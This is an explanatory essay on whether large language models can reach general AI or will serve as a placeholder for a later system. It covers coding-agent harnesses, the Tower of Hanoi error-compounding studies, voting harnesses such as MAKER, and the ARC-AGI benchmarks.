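# Are Large Language Models a Route to General AI That Can Do Software Engineering, or a Placeholder for Later Systems?

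## Language models, coding agents and the placeholder argument

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text and then, usually, to follow instructions and solve problems. LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding agents, which read, write, run and test software over many steps. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs can become general AI (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work that people do, including work it was not specifically trained for. Some think they can, perhaps with additions, while others think they are a detour. The placeholder argument falls between these positions. It holds that LLMs are too limited to be general AI but will make AI-driven software engineering work, and that a better system will later replace them.

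### How a language model works

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text (the bar means "given"):

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

During the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text. At each position, the training program computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units, to reduce the penalty slightly, and repeats this an enormous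 number of times. Almost all LLMs since 2017 have used a network design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention lets the network use information from earlier tokens when it processes each new one. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion. Scaling means using more weights, more text and more computing power.

To write, the system picks a token according to the computed probabilities, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. Critics often object that LLMs are "just predicting the next token". A July 2026 article on the search for alternatives, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, accepts this as a description of the mechanism, but adds that models have had to build complex representations of language to predict as well as they now do. (The publication shares its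 name with the network design.)

An LLM's weights stay fixed after training, even if a user corrects the model a hundred times in one conversation. LLMs are also stateless, which means that they don't retain the conversation and the surrounding software has to send everything relevant again with each request (Valente, 2026, *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*). The text sent with a request is the model's context, and its size is limited. An ordinary LLM therefore lacks continual learning, the lasting improvement from experience that a new employee shows on the job.

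Developers have since added two things to this basic recipe. One is the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, wrote at the end of 2025 that it helps because it brings relevant information into the context, where the model can use it, and because further training can teach the model to choose tokens that lead towards a useful reply.

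Much of that further training is now reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task whose answer a program can check, such as writing a function that must pass a set of tests. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the model's sequence of tokens more likely if the tests pass and less likely if they fail. When this stage ends, the weights freeze again. Transformer credits RLVR with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, though most of the models' knowledge still comes from pretraining on human text. Sanfilippo thinks that with RLVR the supply of text no longer limits scaling, because a task such as making a program run faster can keep yielding a clear reward for a very long time.

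### One bug, step by step

A straight LLM is a model that produces text from a prompt without tools, outside memory or repeated checking. It can propose a correction to a program, but it cannot open the program's files or test whether the correction works. Tool calling lets a model do both. As *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes it, the model writes text in a set format that names an action. Ordinary software around the model carries out the action and adds the result to the context. This software is called the harness, or scaffolding. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, applies the term "scaffolding" to code built around an LLM, not to changes inside the model, such as further training. The model inside the harness is called the backend. Together they make a coding agent, which *Agentic Much?* (2026) defines as an LLM running in a loop, with access to tools, to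 complete a given goal.

Valente built a small coding agent, Ark, to show the parts clearly. It has 1,471 lines of Python, including 18 for its central loop. The model can choose among five tools: list the files in a folder, read a file, search for a string, run the tests, or finish by submitting a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. One of Valente's test tasks concerns a small online shop with an off-by-one error in the code that divides its catalogue into pages, the sort of fault that makes a page begin or end one product away from where it should. The bug report reads like an ordinary complaint on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and does not name the faulty file.

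| Step | What the model does | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report | Writes a brief thought and requests one action | Copies the project to a temporary folder; sends the report, standing instructions and a record of recent steps |
| Search the files | Names a folder to list, a string to find or a file to open | Carries out the request inside the temporary folder and records the output |
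| Edit | Works out the cause and writes a patch | Corrects miscounted line numbers in the patch, asks the user for approval and applies it |
| Run the tests | Requests a test run when the task calls for one | Runs a fixed test command and records what passed and failed |
| Retry or stop | Uses the results to write a further request, or ends the task | Sends the new results back; halts the run after a maximum number of rounds |

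Using gpt-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, Ark repaired the pagination fault in six tool calls and 18 seconds. Nothing in the harness concerns pagination. The model diagnosed the fault and wrote the patch, but it accessed files only through the harness.

The loop matters most when an attempt fails. *Agentic Much?* describes an agent that adds a feature by editing the code until it compiles, guided by the compiler's error messages, and then editing until the tests pass. How far this can be trusted depends on the tests. In another of Valente's tasks, Ark had to make the shop reject orders that lacked a customer or products, and its patch passed every test it could run. Hidden tests then included a customer record with no id field, and the program failed with the wrong kind of error. Ark solved eight of the ten tasks. Valente ran each task once, on a program of only a few files, so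 the result demonstrates the mechanism but is a poor guide to what the strongest agents of late 2026 can do.

Commercial agents are far larger, but Valente found the same control loop in OpenAI's Codex CLI and in the open-source agent OpenCode. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source agents and found that they offer the model between zero and 37 kinds of action. But every agent that lets the model act by itself supports reading, searching, editing and running code. A new backend would therefore operate under much the same conditions in any of them.

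### The argument and its two readings

The placeholder argument has three premises:

1. A straight LLM has fundamental limits, which more data and computing power will not remove, and these keep it short of general AI.
2. Systems built on LLMs can do software engineering all the same.
3. A better backend later takes over from the LLM.

Premises 1 and 2 are compatible because the limits apply to the model working alone, while the engineering is done by a system in which tests catch errors, files hold notes and the model can try again. Opinion on premise 2 has changed quickly. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer and a co-founder of OpenAI, called AI agents slop and said they would need another decade. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he tried some newer coding agents two months later and said he had never felt so far behind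 as a programmer. One person's change of mind is weak evidence about the quality of software, but it carries some weight because he had just argued the opposite.

Premise 3 is ambiguous. On the swap reading, the tools and working practices stay the same and only the model changes. A successor is a system that replaces LLMs as the backend and differs from them in architecture, training method or both. Companies will by then have harnesses, test suites, permissions and review habits that suit LLM agents, and the successor will use them too. If little or nothing else has to change, it is a drop-in replacement. On the research reading, LLMs do the research that produces the successor, whether or not anybody keeps the old tools afterwards.

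The swap reading requires somebody to invent the successor, possibly without any help from LLMs. The successor must also be able to work through an existing harness, which means reading text and writing tool calls in the right format. The research reading requires LLM-based agents to be good at AI research. That goes beyond premise 2, because writing the code for an experiment takes less skill than knowing which experiment to run.

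Swapping one LLM for another is already routine. Valente first ran Ark on two open-weight models of the Qwen family, found that they often broke the required format or wrote unreliable patches, and replaced them with gpt-5.4-mini. Ark's users can set the provider and model name in a configuration file. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) observes that harnesses and models evolve largely independently, and its research design depends on this because it holds the model constant across 35 releases of the harness. It also notes that developers reportedly train some models for use with particular harnesses, which would make a swap less straightforward. In each of these cases the new backend is another LLM, so they don't show whether a different kind of system would fit.

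In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten gives a reason to expect a replacement fairly soon. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that if a wait has lasted *a* years, the chance of it lasting at least *t* more is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, so a comparable invention has a 25% chance of arriving within three years (1 − 9/12) and a 50% chance within nine. An advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. The new design would then spread quickly, because the data centres already exist and the laboratories already have other proposals that they would try if LLM scaling stalled.

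The calculation uses only dates, so its result depends heavily on which inventions count. Alexander's own list of landmarks continues with chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024. Counting from 2024 shortens the wait for an even chance of a replacement to two years. His argument is also about how soon a replacement might arrive, and he leaves open whether it would work with the tools people have built around LLMs.

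### Who has argued that LLMs will build their successor

An early version of the idea that LLMs could develop their own successor appeared in an online reply to Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects general AI to come from a different kind of algorithm. The commenter suggested that developers might scale LLMs to training runs of about 10²⁹ operations within a few years. The resulting system might be clunky and unsuitable for many purposes, yet "barely sufficient" to develop a more reasonable architecture in another one or two years. The commenter did not predict this outcome but knew of no argument strong enough to rule it out, and claimed that nobody could know beforehand which way the experiment would go.

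Victor Taelin, a programmer, was much bolder in an October 2025 post, which the forum thread *LLMs are not AGI but will provide instruments for AGI in 2026* quotes at length. Taelin described LLMs as "big memorization/interpolation machines" that were incapable of scientific discovery, inefficient with unfamiliar concepts, and neither enough for AGI nor converging on it. Taelin still thought AGI would more likely than not arrive in 2026, because something like GPT-6 would automate so much human research and development that AGI would follow within six months of the model's public launch.

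A reader of the thread saw a contradiction in saying that LLMs are bad at discovery but can automate research. The answer was that LLMs can quickly search published ideas and write the code to test them. They can also produce new ideas, and although most of these are garbage, better testing would pick out the good ones. This resolves the contradiction only if AI research is held back by too little testing rather than by the lack of an idea that nobody has had, since testing existing ideas faster will not supply a new one.

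Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, said in the July 2026 Transformer article that scaling need not solve continual learning by itself. The scaled-up model "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher." But Marblestone thinks it is too hard for LLMs to get outside the current paradigm, and does not expect this any time soon. Others in the field are betting on automated AI researchers within a year or two.

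Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has come close to the same idea. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus quotes him as betting that there is another architecture to find, as big a gain over transformers as transformers were over LSTMs (an earlier design for handling text), and as saying that he would use AI to help look for it. Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, takes this as a retreat from Altman's earlier confidence about knowing how to build AGI, and points out that Altman did not claim to have found the architecture. The remark fits the placeholder argument well, but someone who thinks LLMs could reach AGI and wants a faster route would probably say the same thing.

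In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes responds to the research reading that LLMs will probably help researchers find the new paradigm, but only as other tools have, such as PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. Byrnes describes a narrower disagreement in *Can you expand your argument why LLM will not reach AGI?* The other person in that exchange imagines a billion AI researchers of the highest talent, and Byrnes replies that if those researchers' job is to invent a better paradigm, the two of them disagree less than it might seem. Byrnes and the defenders of the research reading both accept premise 1 and expect a successor, but they disagree about how much LLMs will contribute to finding it.

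### Rival positions

The simplest rival view is that LLMs are enough for general AI, and a 2026 Comment in *Nature* argues that they have already achieved it. In the passages quoted in *Well, That Happened Fast*, the Comment uses a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do, and concludes that current LLMs have it insofar as individual humans do. If so, premise 1 is false and LLMs are not placeholders for a later general AI.

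Byrnes uses a different test for general AI, which is whether a system can carry out projects such as writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, with no human intervention. By that standard, general AI does not exist yet. The *Nature* authors and Byrnes could agree about everything present systems can and cannot do and still disagree about whether general AI has arrived, so part of the dispute over premise 1 is about what the term means.

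Sanfilippo represents the view that LLMs suffice with additions. He writes that it is not impossible for them to lead to AGI without any fundamentally new paradigm, and he expects the next large gains to come from applying better reinforcement learning to them. He also thinks many quite different architectures could probably lead to AGI. AISafety.info describes an early belief that progress in scaffolding would be almost trivial and might even be enough to produce AGI, which did not happen. In an interview quoted by Transformer, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some innovation, but he put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%.

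Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, regards LLMs as a detour. He denies that scaling them will produce human-level AI and is building a different design. Byrnes takes a more radical view. He argues that the human cortex is a roughly uniform learning algorithm, and that the whole design of the brain has to fit into a rather small genome. With that one design, humans invented farming, science and rockets, none of which has much to do with survival on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a simple, far more powerful algorithm still to be discovered. He guesses that it could reach human level with a thousandth of the computing power used to train the LLMs of 2022, perhaps on a single gaming graphics card.

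The example of the brain shows that an algorithm other than an LLM can produce general intelligence, but not that LLMs cannot. Byrnes believes they cannot, though he expressly declines to argue for this and admits he could be wrong. His picture also poses a problem for the swap reading, because an AI that can work out for itself how to do an unfamiliar job, as a person does, has little need of a harness made for LLMs. It might well be able to use one, as a human programmer could, but the harness would no longer be a reason for its success.

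### What still counts as a language model

How much these positions conflict depends on what people count as a large language model. Sanfilippo defines the term by architecture and by how the model generates text. He argues that a model with a chain of thought is still the same network producing one token after another, and he accuses critics who now call it something different of lying to hide that they changed their minds.

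This correctly describes how the model writes, but its training has changed in a way that matters to the critics. In pretraining, the right answer at each step is whatever token a human author wrote next. RLVR rewards a whole attempt that passes a check, and no human text supplies the answer. Someone who argued years ago that a network trained only to imitate text would never reason well can fairly claim that today's models do not test that argument. But that person cannot cite the old limits against today's models without showing that they persist.

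Tools also make it difficult to decide what counts as an LLM. When Ark repaired the shop's catalogue, it needed its harness to find the right file and run the tests. A straight LLM might have written the same patch if a person had pasted in the file. Byrnes's commenter counted the whole system as an LLM, including a harness that gathers new data, trains an adjusted version of the model and puts it to work. The commenter noted that such a system could run many algorithms that people do not think of as LLMs, at an unreasonable but possibly affordable cost. Under that definition, premise 3 could hardly come true, because almost any successor that grew out of the system would still count as an LLM. If only the straight LLM counts, premise 1 is easy to accept but has little bearing on the products that people use. Byrnes makes the riskier prediction that LLMs will fall short even with images,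 sound, RLVR and scaffolding.

In most cases, pretraining is a usable way to distinguish LLMs from other systems. A model that first learned to predict text remains an LLM however much reinforcement learning follows, while a system that learned everything from its own trial and error is not one. It is harder to classify a transformer that was pretrained on text but keeps changing its weights as it works. Sanfilippo's camp would call it an LLM with an addition. Marblestone gives this ability as an example of what an AI researcher might invent, so under the placeholder argument the same system could count as the successor, and both sides could claim to have been right.

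### What would count against each premise

Premise 1 would fail if an LLM with no tools and no retraining did unfamiliar intellectual work at a human level across many fields. It would be weakened if a limit that critics had called fundamental disappeared as models grew. If the limit disappeared only once the model had tools, premise 1 would survive in its literal form, but Byrnes's stronger version would not. An LLM-based agent that built Byrnes's billion-dollar company unaided would refute the stronger version outright.

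The failure of Ark's order-checking patch is a small example of what would count against premise 2. If agents kept producing changes that pass the visible tests but break something else, and the rate of such failures stopped falling as models and harnesses improved, LLM-based software engineering would continue only to assist human engineers. A few failures on particular tasks would not be enough to show this, since human engineers also ship bugs.

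The swap reading of premise 3 would fail if a successor arrived and needed quite different tools, or if LLMs reached general AI first. The research reading would fail if people found the successor and used LLMs for little more than typing and searching, as Byrnes expects, or if LLM-based researchers kept improving LLMs and never moved to a different approach, as Marblestone suspects. The premise needs a date, because no observation can refute a claim that a replacement will come "later". Taelin gave a date, and OpenAI has since released models under the GPT-6 name. Less than a month of 2026 remains, and the strongest public systems are still LLMs.

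## The Tower of Hanoi tests: do errors and fixed computation set a ceiling?

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The goal is to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty. The puzzle is a convenient test because a short program can check every move. It has been used to test two formal arguments for premise 1, the claim that a straight LLM has limits that scaling will not remove. The first argument is that small errors accumulate until any long answer is almost certain to be wrong, and the second is that a transformer does too little computation per token to reason.

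### Compounding errors

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, put the error argument in one line. Let e be the probability that a newly written token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(all correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has about a 0.004% chance. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this. He was still telling a seminar in September 2025 that LLMs "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

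Better training lowers e, but under this formula that only delays the decline. The chance of success falls to one half after about 0.69/e tokens, or 69 tokens when e is 1% and 693 when it is 0.1%. The table applies the formula to Hanoi, with one chance of error per move instead of per token.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect run, 1% error per move | Chance of a perfect run, 0.1% error per move |
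|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | effectively zero | effectively zero |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move can look like a sudden collapse on a plot of success against the number of disks.

The algebra is sound, and the dispute is about what it assumes. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

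If an answer has to be flawless, only the first error counts, so the formula holds even when errors are not independent, as long as the chance of a first error at each step stays at e. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models how errors left in the context could make later errors more likely, but by then the answer is already wrong. For the same reason, *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) is mistaken to treat the formula as an upper bound because one error leads to others. For a given average error rate, more answers are error-free when errors cluster together.

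The other two assumptions are weaker. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate on a few key tokens, while grammar and context almost determine the rest. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens are always right, the whole answer is correct 82% of the time. This argument applies better to ordinary prose than to Hanoi, where every move contains a decision.

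Models also correct themselves partway through an answer. Miranda proposes testing whether a process with recovery describes LLMs better than LeCun's formula does. Suppose that at each step a model goes off track with probability 0.01 or, if already off track, returns with probability 0.1. The share of steps it spends on track then settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the task is. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a decline with length, but it does so by assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which is the point in dispute. Experiments are needed to measure how often models recover and how much a checker outside the model helps them.

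### Computation per token

LeCun also objected in his lecture that LLMs perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and passes through them once for each token it writes. A longer context adds more parallel work, but it doesn't lengthen the chain of steps in which each depends on the last. Some problems, such as deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets, seem to need a chain that grows with the input.

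*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows when it writes intermediate tokens before answering. The number of these tokens depends on the input length, n.

| Intermediate tokens | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a small class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
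| About log n | At most those that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Adds the simulation of any finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads |
| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by some power of n |

The gain comes from feeding each output token back into the network, so the text serves as a memory that the model can update. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that simulates t steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by writing t tokens.

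The limits on a transformer that answers at once depend on unproved but widely believed conjectures about complexity classes. They also concern inputs of every length, so a large model might still handle every case anyone needs. The positive results show that suitable weights exist in an idealised transformer, whose attention spreads evenly over the tokens it selects and whose numerical precision grows with the length of the text. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues proved a related result for finite precision. These results don't guarantee that training will find such weights, or that a trained model will write thousands of tokens without an error. Merrill and Sabharwal add that solving every problem in P would probably take too many steps to be practical.

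The objection about fixed computation therefore fails against an LLM that writes a chain of thought, though it holds for one that must answer immediately. Hanoi mainly tests the error argument, because each move takes little computation. When the move's number is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counted from the right, shows which disk to move. Move 12 is 1100, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

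### Apple's puzzles and the replies

Researchers at Apple made Hanoi a standard test. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems whose difficulty they could adjust and whose answers models were less likely to have seen than those of well-known mathematics tests. They used four puzzles:

- Tower of Hanoi.
- Checker Jumping, in which two rows of n checkers swap places by sliding and jumping, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
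- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another's agent unless their own is there.
- Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

The main experiments compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek with and without a long chain of thought. The models had up to 64,000 tokens, no tools and 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked their moves. The versions without a long chain of thought did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on large ones. In Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

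A constant error rate does not explain all of these results. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1%. At that rate it should solve an 11-move puzzle about 90% of the time. Yet it went wrong after about four moves in River Crossing with three pairs, which has an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of this puzzle are scarce on the web. If so, the model's familiarity with a puzzle matters as well as the puzzle's length.

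Critics objected that the models had run out of tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens, 64,000 tokens can hold the solution for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks, but pointed out that the collapse came well before that limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move came around move 40 of 255. They also had DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, to check whether random sampling was causing the errors. It did slightly worse, which suggests that many of its errors were systematic.

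The objection about River Crossing was right. Puzzles with six or more pairs need a boat that holds four people, but the study's boat held only three, so they had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles and noted that the models were already failing at three pairs.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that writing out a long list of easy moves is a poor measure of reasoning. It instead asked models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and other models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The test was preliminary, and the program is a textbook exercise that the models had probably seen. Shojaee and colleagues made a similar point in reply, and compared the critics to a student who complains that a mathematics exam requires integration by hand when software can give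 the answers instantly. Their reply is reasonable if the question is what a model can work out in its own text, but it matters less for software engineering, where the job is to write the program.

### Noise or failed reasoning

Later studies disagree about why the collapse happens. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses nine kinds of puzzle, describes Hanoi as a task where performance collapses once the solution is too long for the model to keep track of the disks. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, attribute the collapse to noise in attention, which gives slightly wrong weights to the tokens in the context. They argue that these errors add up in a long, repetitive task, and that the model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold.

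Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, the level of noise, and q, the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. The model is nearly perfect for a while and then fails quickly, with no separate breakdown of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They report that a formula of LeCun's form, with a constant chance of error at each token, fits such data poorly.

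For Hanoi, they scrambled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not help, and put an explicit method in the prompt. Accuracy collapsed as it had in Apple's study, and their curve fit the results. That is only moderate evidence for the mechanism, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many things. The curve also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt forced the model to use one fixed method. Their result on multiplication is more persuasive. A prompt that made Flash label each digit with its place value raised its accuracy above that of the stronger Pro model with an ordinary prompt. If rewording the prompt can remove many errors, the network's design alone does not determine the error rate.

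### A million moves by voting

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, accepted that the model would make errors and built a harness to catch them. Their system, MAKER, solved Hanoi with 20 disks. It makes a separate request for every move, containing the previous move, the current position and a rule for choosing the next move. If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, the rule is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, it is to make the only legal move of another disk. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. Each request omits the rest of the history, so old mistakes and irrelevant text in that history cannot influence the model's answer.

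For each move the harness collects several answers and accepts the first to lead every other by k votes. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and otherwise goes to a single wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ, because it has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones. The right answer therefore wins with probability

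1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, a wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 moves, which leaves only a 34% chance of a perfect run over 1,048,575 moves. Raising k to 4 makes a wrong win about a hundred times rarer and raises the chance of a perfect run to 99%. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks need little more computation per move.

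Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without a long chain of thought, whose error rate was about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, k = 3 gives a 99.9% chance of success under the formula. The harness also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since rambling was a sign that the reasoning had gone wrong. The run needed more than three million requests and got every move right.

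The formula assumes that errors are random, and a few moves came close to violating that assumption. Move 10,241 took 18 votes because the model kept mistaking the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. If the right answer gets only 40% of the votes on some move, requiring a larger lead makes the error more likely. The right answer wins 23% of the time when the required lead is three votes, and less than 2% of the time when it is ten.

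Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this happens in Checker Jumping. In Hanoi, with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but it got a few moves wrong more than half the time once there were 12 checkers on each side. GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting, had the same problem with 15 on each side. Extra votes could not correct these errors for either model.

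Their remedy restores some of the context that MAKER removes. When the votes on a move disagree, the harness prompts the model to write out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it, then takes a vote across these overlapping sequences. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. This took o4-mini from 11 checkers a side to 13, or from 143 moves to 195. The gain is modest, and the method misses any error on which all the first votes agree. But the difficult moves varied a lot between models, so a harness that mixed several models might catch more errors.

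### The model and the harness

At one error in a thousand moves, gpt-4.1-mini had no realistic chance of making a million correct moves by itself. The harness made this possible without changing the model's weights. Premise 1 still holds as literally stated, since a straight LLM does fail at long, exact tasks, although the thresholds in these studies were measured on models that are now out of date. But the Tower of Hanoi, one of the best-known examples, no longer supports the stronger claim that the limits remain even when the model has a harness.

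The literal version is probably weak evidence about general AI. A person who had to recite 1,023 Hanoi moves would probably make a mistake too, and that wouldn't show that people lack general intelligence. The failure on the River Crossing puzzle is better evidence for the critics, because that puzzle takes only 11 moves and so length can't explain the failure.

Coding agents have a better source of correction than voting. A compiler or a test can reject an answer that every copy of the model agrees on, though only if the test covers the fault. Ark's order-checking patch passed every test Ark could run and was still wrong. Software also lacks two things that made the million-move run possible: a known rule for every step, and researchers who had already divided the task into pieces. METR's measurements of long software tasks address more directly how far agents get without them.

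In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini divide the work itself. It split multiplication problems into simpler ones and voted on both the divisions and the answers. With enough votes, it got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and about 95% of the products of two six-digit numbers. But multiplication divides neatly into parts, and a large program may have no obviously right division.

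## The ARC-AGI puzzles: can language models handle unfamiliar problems?

Claude's failure on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle suggested that a model's success depends on whether it has seen similar problems before. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, had designed a test for this weakness in 2019. The test, now called ARC-AGI and in its third version, consists of small visual puzzles that each have their own rule and need no special knowledge. For several years, low scores on it were the standard evidence that LLMs cannot handle unfamiliar problems.

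### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill itself is only the output, and developers can get it in other ways, by building in the answers or by supplying unlimited practice. A chess program can beat every human and still be unable to learn draughts. Roughly, each task adds to a system's intelligence in proportion to

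(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder when the task differs more from what the system has met before. If two systems with the same prior knowledge become equally good at a new task, one after three examples and the other after three million, the first is far more intelligent.

LLMs do badly by this measure because their skill comes from an enormous amount of text. Chollet thought that a pretrained model retrieves and blends patterns from that text, so it should fail on even an easy task that resembles nothing in it. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted the remark this October as a criticism of the industry's preoccupation with LLMs.

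### Three kinds of puzzle

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each an input and its output, followed by an input on its own. The solver has to infer the rule and draw the missing output. In one task, the inputs contain green outlines on a black background, and in the outputs every cell that an outline completely encloses has turned yellow.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format, but its tasks combine several rules. A task might show a strip of coloured shapes with different numbers of holes, above a field of grey blobs. The solver must realise that the strip is a key and give each blob the colour of the shape with the same number of holes. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 for the first version. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests.

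ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions on what the controls do or how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. In a game called ls20, the keys move a block through a maze. Some tiles change a pattern shown elsewhere on the screen, and the player has to work out that this pattern must match the one on a door. Later levels add complications.

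The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the AI takes a, it scores

(h/a)²

up to a cap. Taking twice as many moves as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Reasoning between moves is free.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline is roughly the median result of those who finished. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed it. So when the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each game on their first attempt, not that a typical person would solve them all.

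### The results

GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version of ARC-AGI in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to figures from Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. A program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations reached about 20% in 2020 without any language model. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to novel tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the cost at $4,500 per task for o3 and $12 for GPT-5.2 about a year later, though part of the saving came from running fewer attempts in parallel.

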